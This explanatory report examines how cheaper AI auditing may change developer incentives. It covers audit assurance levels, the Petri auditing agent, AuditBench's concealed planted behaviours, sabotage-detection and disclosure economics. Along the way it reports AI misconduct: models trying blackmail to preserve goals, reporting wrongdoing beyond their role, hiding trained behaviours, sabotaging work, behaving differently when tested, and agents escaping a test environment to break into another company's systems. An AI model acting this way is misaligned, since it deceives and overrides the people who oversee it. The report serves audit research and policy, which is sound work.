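# How Cheap Auditing Changes the Incentives of AI Model Developers

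## What an AI audit is and what makes one cheap

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims or standards and reports a conclusion. The claim might be that a chatbot refuses to help build weapons, or that a company follows its own safety policy. An evaluation is a narrower test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of scored hacking exercises. Evaluations supply much of the evidence in an audit, but someone still has to compare the score with a claim and take responsibility for the conclusion.

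Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models near the limit of current capability, because a serious fault in one of them can reach every product built on it. Checking them takes scarce specialists. Auditing agents, which are AI systems that probe another model for faults and report them, now do part of that work more cheaply. Nobody has directly measured how model developers, their customers and regulators behave when checking gets cheaper, and plausible arguments support opposite predictions.

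### Who does the checking

The developer, the company that trains the model, checks it first. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, describes a typical process in which internal teams assess the model's capabilities and then its safeguards. A developer can also set up an internal audit function, a unit that examines the company's controls and reports directly to the board, as is standard in listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that checks at AI developers extend that far into governance. Internal staff can see more than any outsider, but they work for a company that wants to release its product.

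A deployer, an organisation that buys or builds on a model and puts it to use, has its own reasons to check the model, because its clients will complain to it when something goes wrong. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* (2026) asks buyers to carry out full due diligence and understand the terms of use. In practice, many business customers ask for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a company's security controls. Such a report can be sound and still not show whether the model deceives its users.

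Third-party auditors are separate from both the developer and its customers, regardless of who pays them. Governments want more of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption. These auditors often build on the developer's own work. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's Claude models might act against the company's interests. They published their findings alongside an internal review and an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) received the unredacted report, written answers to questions and a draft of the internal review, and it interviewed key employees.

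### One audit from start to finish

A later METR review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that a model might automate research and development. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe by this route was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. Deciding the scope of a review costs little money, but it limits what anyone can later conclude from the result. This review, for example, did not cover how useful the model would be to a criminal.

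An audit also needs access. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, and METR also drew on what it had learned in a previous review (METR, 2026). The developer bears most of the burden of providing access, in staff time and the risk of leaks, and the auditor depends on what it receives. Access can be much more limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

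Then somebody runs tests and reads the results. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". This stage requires skilled labour from the auditor, and across the field a mix of philanthropists and developers pays for it. The auditor is the first to use the results, because it has to reach a judgement.

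METR found the evidence in the report inadequate, and wrote that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations supported it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. An auditor who only checked the report against a list would have missed half of this judgement. Boards, regulators, customers and the public rely on the judgement, and most pay nothing towards it directly.

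METR reported its findings in a public summary and a full document with an appendix on its methods. The last step is to fix the faults found. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an updated version that covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its report. If an audit finds a fault in the model itself, the developer has to retrain it, add safeguards or hold back the release, which costs money and causes delay. The model's users benefit, provided someone tests the repaired version.

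### How deep an audit goes

Two audits of the same model can take very different amounts of effort. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage introduced a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and a January 2026 paper on frontier auditing, written with coauthors at dozens of organisations. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
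|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal papers | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside the model, safety documents, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in places they did not sample; long-running concealment |
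| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

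Auditors at AAL-1 take the company's statements largely at face value, while those at AAL-4 assume that it will cheat if it can. Brundage and his coauthors counted METR's 2025 review among the first audits at AAL-1. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 infeasible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope of audits at AAL-2 and above the most expansive in the literature, but proposes adding a check on whether the people involved understand their own systems.

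The level measures how thoroughly the auditors examined the system, not how safe it is. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with great confidence that the safeguards are poor. A high level also doesn't make up for a weak standard, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites a survey of the field that found the available standards minimal at best.

### Two meanings of "cheap"

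An audit can become cheap either because the same evidence costs less to produce or because the buyer pays less for less evidence. The second kind is sometimes a sensible purchase, since a low-stakes product may need only a light check, and readers can tell from an accurate AAL-1 label that the audit was limited. It becomes a problem when buyers can't tell which kind they are being offered.

A hypothetical example shows why an audit's price doesn't tell us how well it detects faults. Suppose that 10 in every 100 models have a serious fault. The usual audit costs $100,000 and has a detection rate of 60 per cent, meaning that it has a 60 per cent chance of finding a serious fault if there is one. Two firms offer audits for $40,000. Firm A uses an auditing agent to run the same tests, and its staff read the results as carefully as before. Firm B runs a fifth of the tests and skips the interviews,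 which cuts its detection rate to 15 per cent. Neither firm raises false alarms.

| | Price | Faults found in 100 models | Cost per fault found | Chance that a passed model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual audit | $100,000 | 6 | $1.7 million | 4.3% |
| Firm A | $40,000 | 6 | $0.7 million | 4.3% |
| Firm B | $40,000 | 1.5 | $2.7 million | 8.6% |

Firm B passes every sound model and 85 per cent of the faulty ones, so its pass barely lowers the 10 per cent chance of a faulty model that a customer would face with no audit. This is close to a superficial audit, whose result would be much the same whether or not the system was safe. A favourable result for a faulty model is a false pass, and Firm B issues more than twice as many of these as Firm A. Its audit also costs more per fault found than the old audit. Yet Firms A and B charge the same price, and their reports are identical for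 most models.

Telling the firms apart requires cases where the right answer is already known. Goyal and colleagues built such cases for three audit tasks. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the target model they could see. How well one of these resources could substitute for another depended heavily on the task. For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, seeing inside the model added little. More queries and a larger auditor helped most, and cheaper computing lowers the cost of both.

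The results were different for detecting lies by language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no view inside the model scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with that view and all 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. In the remaining task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. If a developer refuses further access, cheaper testing may not help auditors detect some kinds of fault.

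These were laboratory tasks, two of them on very small models, so the exact rates will not carry over to a commercial audit. Measured scores can also mislead buyers. With the most data and full access, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. A cheap method can match an expensive one on familiar faults but perform much worse than it on new ones.

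### What might happen when audits get cheaper

One prediction is that developers will test more often and fix more faults. A company that could previously afford a thorough check only before release could run one every week during training, when faults are easier to fix. It could do so privately, without risking bad publicity. This prediction assumes that developers already wanted to find faults, since they would rather learn of them from their own tests than from customers, and that price was the obstacle.

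The opposite prediction is based on the incentives of those who request audits. A regulator or deployer that requests an audit seldom pays the full cost, and a lower price makes the request easier to defend. If those who request audits cannot judge their depth, auditors will compete on price and speed, as Firm B does. Developers may also run several tests and publish only the favourable results. Brundage, who wants far more auditing, worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. He also expects that the best audits will always take some money and time, because they require computing power and skilled labour.

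Both could happen at once, for different faults. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models with audits of governance, such as rules on who may approve a release. Model audits cost the most and go out of date fastest, because new models and new ways of tricking them keep appearing. Governance audits cost less and last longer. Cheap automated tests should therefore matter most for faults that show up in a model's behaviour, where it is useful to test often. They reveal much less about whether managers overrule the safety team, and growing demand for governance audits might mainly produce paperwork.

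The outcome of interest is fewer harmful faults in systems that people use, and more audits do not always produce it, as the invented firms show. Suppose developers properly repair 80 per cent of the faults that auditors find. At the old price, they spend $3 million to audit 30 of the 100 models, chosen at random, which removes 1.4 faults on average. At the new price, they spend $4 million to have Firm B audit all 100, but this removes only 1.2 faults. Sending the same 100 models to Firm A would have removed 4.8.

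Even a count of faults found can mislead, since it may fall because models have improved or because auditors have stopped looking hard. The calculation above also assumes that the number of faulty models stays at ten, but in practice it would change as developers responded to audits. A company may build more carefully from the start if it expects a thorough audit. If it expects an easy pass, it may release a riskier model sooner, and its customers, reassured by the report, may drop their own checks. Either reaction could have a larger effect than the faults auditors catch directly.

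## Measured costs of auditing AI models

Auditing agents have made it much cheaper to test a model and sort through the results. Public cost data cover this part of an audit fairly well, but include less about access, expert judgement and responsibility for the conclusion, which make up a larger share of the total cost as testing gets cheaper.

### How an auditing agent works

Petri, an open-source auditing agent that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates work that researchers used to do by hand. To test whether models will resort to blackmail to preserve their goals, a researcher following the manual process Anthropic describes would design a scenario, build the fake emails, documents and software tools for it, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results. Petri does everything after the design. The researcher still chooses the question and revises the scenario after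 seeing the results.

To use Petri, a researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of the situation to explore. Petri gives the seed to an auditor model, which makes a plan and then simulates every person and piece of software the target model interacts with. The auditor writes the target's system prompt and the user's messages, invents tools such as an email account, and makes up their outputs. If a line of questioning is unproductive, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. Petri runs many seeds in parallel.

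A judge model then reads each finished transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 of these scales. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 on each scale, with a written reason that cites particular messages. Finally, a person sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most worrying ones.

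Automation saved researchers work in one of Anthropic's early studies. They placed models as agents in fictional companies, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. They then changed one feature of the story at a time, which by hand would have meant building another set of files and rerunning the test for each variant. Models tried to report the wrongdoing more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act, and some tried even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

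In Petri's first run, Anthropic tested 14 frontier models on 111 seed scenarios, for a total of 1,554 pairings. It described the results as very provisional because 111 scenarios leave many unusual situations untested and the AI auditor has limitations. Anthropic also reported that a researcher can test a new idea with only minutes of hands-on effort. That figure covers only setting up the test, and interpreting the results can take much longer.

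### Later versions and what a run costs

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) brought the library to 181 seeds. It also added a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting, since many models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic ran every seed with two auditor models and had three judge models score each transcript, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each target. Some of the savings from automation were therefore used to test each model more heavily.

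In May 2026, Anthropic released a third version of Petri and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral. The new version works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, and has an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that with Dish, the auditor no longer makes up the target's instructions and tools. Dish runs the real software the model is deployed with, inside an isolated container, and the auditor has to work with the instructions and tools that software supplies. To test an unreleased product this realistically, an outside auditor needs the developer to hand over the software.

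Petri is free, but users pay API fees for the models it runs on. Meridian Labs estimates that a full default run, with more than 170 seeds and up to 30 turns each, takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend". According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor model usually uses the most tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, because it sees the whole conversation at every turn. Users can save money by allowing fewer turns or choosing cheaper models. But Meridian Labs warns that a weak auditor model is the most common cause of disappointing audits, and that a weak judge's scores can be noisy enough to hide real differences between targets.

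### How often an agent finds a planted fault

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing agents on 56 models with known faults, built from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They planted in each model one of 14 behaviours, such as a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations on AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

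The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten guesses right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool has the target model continue raw text instead of chatting, which can reveal things the model hides when it answers as an assistant. A second model writes many varied openings, runs the target on all of them and passes the results to the investigator. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with plain chat, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

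The 58.0% figure averages very different results. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours by training models on either documents that described them or example conversations that showed them. They also used two kinds of concealment training. The milder kind taught models to imitate answers that revealed nothing, while the harder kind, KTO, also penalised confessions. Before any concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts, and KTO cut confessions to under 2%, according to Anthropic. Even after KTO, the best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours planted through documents. On models trained on example conversations and then KTO, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

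More evidence did not always help either, so an audit firm could pay for an extra tool and find fewer faults. Investigators who could read summaries and transcripts from a Petri run succeeded 30.9% of the time, slightly less often than those with plain chat. They were better at spotting a model that agreed with users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, against 17) but worse at spotting one with strong views on animal welfare (37 of 64, against 60). They asked the target about a third as many questions, and many of those followed ideas taken from Petri.

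These percentages are not detection rates for real audits, because the investigator knew there was something to find and a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. But they used a small model as the investigator, and they expect that more capable agents may get more out of the same tools.

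A later paper, *Introspection Adapters* (2026), describes a small add-on, trained on other models with known behaviours, that gets a model to report what it has learned. The add-on beat every other method tried on AuditBench. *WaXup* (November 2026) improved on it by blending existing models to create more training examples, which avoids the cost of training new ones. Both methods require access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. Neither result shows how much a stronger investigator would help.

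The benchmark also has faults. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of its smaller models, built on Qwen3-14B, before using them and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. Missing a behaviour that a model barely has says little about the auditor's ability. The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

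### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of the models that do the testing has followed two opposite trends. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. For each one they fitted an equation of the form

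log(price) = *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × time,

where the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark and *c* gives the change over time at a fixed level of performance. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given performance fell by about 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate a tenfold fall takes between 12 and 17 months.

The estimates are uncertain. For science questions, the central estimate was a fall by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For software repair, the researchers had only 13 suitable data points, and the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, which is consistent with no fall. This makes audit costs harder to forecast, because software repair is the closest of the three to the long, many-step tests that auditors give to agents.

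Over the same period, the price of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall tenfold but a small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best model costs ten times as much to run. Across all the models in their data, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

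Both trends affect the cost of audits. Repeating last year's test on last year's model quickly gets cheaper. But a developer mainly wants to check its newest model, which is usually expensive to run, and it may need a strong auditor model to do so. So cheaper models lower the cost of an audit only if the auditor doesn't keep moving to more expensive ones.

Testing agents can be expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles the cost, as of June 2026, of running three frontier models once through each of five benchmarks.

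| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Cheapest model | Most expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 500 | $715 | $935 |
| SWT-bench | Writing tests that expose bugs | 500 | $460 | $810 |
| Commit0 | Building software libraries | 54 | $64 | $674 |
| GAIA | General assistant work | 165 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs that involve images | 517 | $641 | $2,270 |

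The cost of testing an AI agent depends heavily on the model and the software around it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed 242 runs from a public leaderboard, which together cost about $46,000, or $190 each on average. The most expensive run cost $2,829. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of a single task ranged from $0.08 to $32. These sums are trivial for a large developer, though they add up if a team repeats the tests after every change. For a university group or a small non-profit auditor, a few dozen runs could use up a year's testing budget.

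Researchers have found several ways to cut the cost of testing agents. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, ran 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen to cover different kinds of problem. For one agent, this cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. Ndzomga kept only tasks of medium difficulty, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranked agents in nearly the same order, but predicted their scores much less accurately. Shi and colleagues kept all the tasks but stopped each run once its outcome looked predictable, which saved 13% to 26% of the steps.

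These savings suit comparisons of how capable agents are, but they are riskier in a safety audit, which often looks for something rare. If a fault shows up in one task out of 500, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 20% chance of including that task, however accurately it estimates the average. Stopping a run early can also miss a fault. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a bug at step 23 of 45, after which an observer could safely predict success. A safety auditor would still want to see the other 22 steps, in case the agent did something harmful in them.

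AI can also check the tests themselves at low cost. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model check one benchmark task for defects costs about 60 cents on average, or $200 to $400 for a set of 500. Checking a benchmark this way often costs less than running it once, and could keep auditors from drawing conclusions from broken tests.

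### What stays expensive

Cheaper testing does not lower the cost of giving outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It also wants them to have expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and to hold no equity in the company they assess. Few people meet both conditions, and cheaper tokens do not increase their number.

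*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. The researchers mixed these with two harmless models and ran an internal version of Petri, which produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need about 175 hours to read them all.

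The auditing agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. A human researcher using the agent's output found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, and identified all five models correctly within two hours.

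The tool reduced a month of reading to an afternoon. But the reader was Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's actual pre-release audits, and someone less experienced might have taken longer or missed the signs. The task was also fairly easy because these saboteurs made no attempt to hide what they were doing. The harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages less useful than usual.

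Someone also has to confirm what the tools find, and in computer security this work has fallen behind. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found more than 29,000 possible security flaws in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them. The company describes human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. Software flaws are relatively easy to confirm, because an engineer can often show that an attack works. It is harder to establish that a model meant to deceive someone, or that it would behave the same way outside the test.

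Liability is the hardest cost to estimate. An auditor that signs a conclusion may have to pay for insurance and lawyers, and may lose its reputation if the model later causes harm. Better tools might reduce this cost by preventing mistakes, but they could also increase it, because an auditor with a long list of unconfirmed warnings would find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

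### A worked example

Suppose an audit costs 100: 30 for running the tests, 30 for reading the results and 40 for everything else. If new tools cut each of the first two costs to a tenth, from 30 to 3, the total falls only to 46. Even if testing and reading became free, the audit would still cost 40.

The effect on extra testing is larger. Suppose that 10 of the remaining 40 is spent on confirming findings and 30 on access, final judgement and liability. Once the 30 has been paid, running, reading and confirming a second batch of tests costs 16, down from 70. A developer that tests its own model already has access and doesn't need an outsider's signature, so its costs may be closer to 16 than to 46. On these numbers, cheap tools favour frequent internal testing much more than they favour third-party audits.

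| | Old audit | Same audit, new tools | Ten times the tests, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Reading results | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Confirming findings | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Access, final judgement, liability | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **100** | **46** | **190** |

The last column shows the cost if the auditor uses the savings to run ten times as many tests and findings increase in proportion. The audit then costs nearly twice as much as before, and confirming findings accounts for more than half of the total. The actual cost would probably be lower, since many of the extra findings would be repeats. Still, an auditor with a fixed budget would be tempted to leave most of them unconfirmed.

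### From prices to behaviour

Figures like these are not enough to predict what a developer will do when audits get cheaper. A company that used to spend 100 on an audit could now buy two, or buy one for 46 and keep the other 54. To tell which happens, researchers would need to know how many audits developers carried out before and after the price fell, how thorough those audits were and how many faults the developers repaired. Even then, it would be hard to attribute any change to lower prices, because models became more capable and governments took more interest in them over the same years.

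Auditors may not pass lower costs on to buyers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the fall in model prices to competition between providers, but if only a few auditors have the skill and access to check a frontier model, they can use cheaper tools and charge the same fee.

The audit fee may also be a small part of what a developer considers. Suppose a serious fault costs 1,000 to repair, including retraining and the delayed release. When the audit fee falls from 100 to 46, the total cost of finding and fixing that fault falls by about 5%, from 1,100 to 1,046. The lower fee may persuade developers that were put off by the price, but those that avoided audits because of what they might find have almost as much reason to avoid them as before.

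## Economic models of testing, disclosure and inspection

Three older economic models of sellers that know more than their customers apply to cheaper AI audits. When audits are accurate and developers buy them to impress customers, more developers buy them if the fee falls. When developers can repeat a test in private and publish the best result, cheaper testing makes a pass less convincing. When an inspector tries to catch developers that cut corners, cheaper inspections reduce violations, as long as they still find faults.

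### Paying to prove quality

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981 why sellers of good products might reveal their quality even when no law requires it. Suppose the quality of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its model's quality and can prove it for free, but cannot lie about it. Buyers pay what they expect a model to be worth. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5, so any developer with a better model would gain by proving its quality. The remaining silent developers' models would then be worth 0.25 on average, so those with models above 0.25 would gain by disclosing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

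Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia a year later examined what happens when proof costs money. Unravelling then stops partway. Let the audit fee be *c*, and let *t* be the quality at which a developer gains nothing either way from an audit. Developers below *t* stay silent, so buyers pay *t*/2 for an unaudited model. A developer at *t* would keep *t* − *c* after an audit. Setting the two equal gives

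*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

With a fee of 0.30, only the 40% of developers above 0.60 buy an audit. A developer at 0.50 would have 0.20 left after paying the fee, less than the 0.30 that buyers pay for an unaudited model. With a fee of 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.10 and 90% of developers buy audits.

Each model's quality is fixed here, so more audits do not make any model safer. Buyers learn more, and a deployer could use the information to keep weak models out of risky jobs. Otherwise, the audits only move money from worse developers to better ones, and the fees are wasted. Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society, and found no case for making it compulsory. A lower fee can increase the waste. When the fee falls from 0.45 to 0.30, the share of developers buying audits rises from 10% to 40%, so average spending per developer rises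 from 0.045 to 0.12.

The conclusion changes if developers can invest in quality. Suppose that a careless model is worth 0.4 to buyers, while a careful one is worth 0.9 but costs the developer an extra 0.25 to build. Without audits, buyers can't tell the two apart, so no developer spends the extra money and buyers pay 0.4. A developer that builds carefully and buys an audit keeps 0.9 − 0.25 minus the audit fee. At a fee of 0.30 it keeps 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 it would get for a careless model. At a fee of 0.05 it keeps 0.60, so every developer builds carefully and buys an audit.

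All this assumes that the audit is accurate. Suppose instead that it has a detection rate of *d*, and that a careless developer buys an audit in the hope of a false pass. If buyers pay 0.9 for a model that passes and 0.4 for one that fails, this developer expects to earn 0.9 − 0.5*d* − *c*. Building carefully earns more only if *d* is above 50%, whatever the fee. The two hypothetical firms that charged $40,000 would therefore have different effects. Firm A, which had a detection rate of 60%, would keep developers careful. Firm B's rate was only 15%, so every developer who used it would build carelessly. Well-informed buyers would ignore Firm B's passes, while buyers who trusted them would pay 0.9 for models worth 0.4.

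The disclosure model fits AI worst on accuracy, since auditing agents miss many planted faults even when they know one exists. The disclosure model also treats quality as a single number that the developer already knows. An AI model can be good at refusing to help build weapons and bad at admitting mistakes, and its developer may not know either until it tests. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, even the maker of a good product may choose not to disclose its quality, even if disclosure is free. Buyers also may not pay extra to avoid a fault that harms other people.

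Buyers may also fail to treat silence as bad news. Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones posted less often than the worse ones. Their preferred explanation is that the best restaurants stayed silent partly to show that they had no need to boast. Dranove and Jin's 2010 survey of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, lists the failure of unravelling among its main theoretical questions.

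The same theory can also justify less thorough audits. *Certification Design with Common Values* considers paid certificates and finds that a regulator can sometimes get more information to the market by making each certificate less informative, because more sellers then obtain one. Buyers could therefore learn more in total from a light audit that nearly every developer undergoes than from a demanding one that few developers buy. But models of this kind assume that buyers know how little each certificate proves.

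### Testing in private until something passes

A developer can easily repeat a cheap test and doesn't have to tell anyone how many times it has tried. Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 90% of the time, an unsafe one passes 10% of the time, and a buyer initially thinks the two are equally likely. If 100 safe and 100 unsafe models each take the test once, 90 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones pass, so a pass makes the buyer 90% confident that the model is safe.

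If each developer can instead run the test up to ten times in private and publish one pass, practically all of the safe models will have a pass to show. An unsafe model has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten tests, so about 65 of the 100 unsafe models will have one too. A buyer who understands this should be only 61% confident (100/165) that a model with a published pass is safe, while a buyer who thinks the developer ran the test once will still be 90% confident.

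Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, models a researcher who can repeat an experiment in private, and his stopping rule shows how the price of a test affects the number of tries. After each failure, a developer becomes less confident that its model is safe. Say that a deserved pass is worth 1 to the developer and a false pass is worth 0.5, since an unsafe model may cause it trouble later. If *m* is the developer's own confidence that the model is safe, it will run another test whenever

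0.9*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*) × 0.5

is more than the test costs. This expression equals 0.475 before any tests, 0.135 after one failure and 0.060 after two. It never falls below 0.05, because even an unsafe model has one chance in ten of passing.

| Cost of one test | Most tests a developer will run | Unsafe models that get a pass | Buyer's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
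| 0.10 | 2 | 19% | 84% |
| 0.055 | 3 | 27% | 79% |
| 0.04 | No limit | 100% | 50% |

At the lowest price, the developer keeps testing until something passes, and the buyer learns nothing from the result. Expensive tests limit retries, and cheap auditing removes that limit. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) similarly concludes that senders who want to persuade may collect too much data "precisely when they are cheap and plentiful". The ability to hide bad results may also affect what developers build. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) shows that someone who can hide bad outcomes has a reason to choose riskier projects.

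Buyers can respond by asking for more passes. *Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) shows that a sender who hides failures can still persuade by presenting enough favourable results, if each result is accurate enough. In the example, a buyer who knows that developers can run up to ten tests could ask for three passes. Nearly every safe model could get three, but only 7% of unsafe ones could, which restores the buyer's confidence to 93%. If developers could afford 100 tests, the buyer would have to ask for 15 passes for the same confidence. Buyers therefore have to ask for more passes as tests get cheaper, and they need to know roughly how many tests developers can run.

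Economists disagree about how much harm it does when the receiver of test results doesn't know how many tests the sender could have run. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one public experiment and can then run more in private. If the receiver knows the maximum number of private experiments, the sender can prove that it has hidden nothing by using up the rest on uninformative experiments and disclosing them all. If the receiver is uncertain enough about that number, and the sender could gain from selective disclosure, the sender loses credibility and does worse than it would with a binding promise to run only the public experiment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) found that under general conditions the sender loses nothing. Part of the difference is that Arieli and Stewart use a looser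 definition of equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone) and look for at least one equilibrium in which the sender does well. Outsiders rarely know how many tests an AI developer has run, so the case in which the sender loses credibility seems closer to AI.

Registration solves the problem in the example. Before testing, the developer publicly records which test it will run, on which version of the model and how many times, and afterwards it reports every result. Cheap tests then make the evidence stronger, because the buyer sees the results of all the extra runs. If the developer registers one run, a pass again means 90% confidence. If it registers ten, each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine and each failure divides them by nine. Six passes out of ten give odds of 81 to 1 in favour of safety. One pass out of ten, which looked convincing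 when the buyer saw only the pass, gives odds of about 43 million to 1 against.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that covers whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it, and whether the results came from a version other than the released one. To keep test questions secret, an evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code that others can later use to check that the plan has not changed. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) studies a weaker rule, under which anyone who publishes a result must also publish all earlier ones. A developer that published a pass on its tenth try would also have to publish the nine failures, but could still hide any later results.

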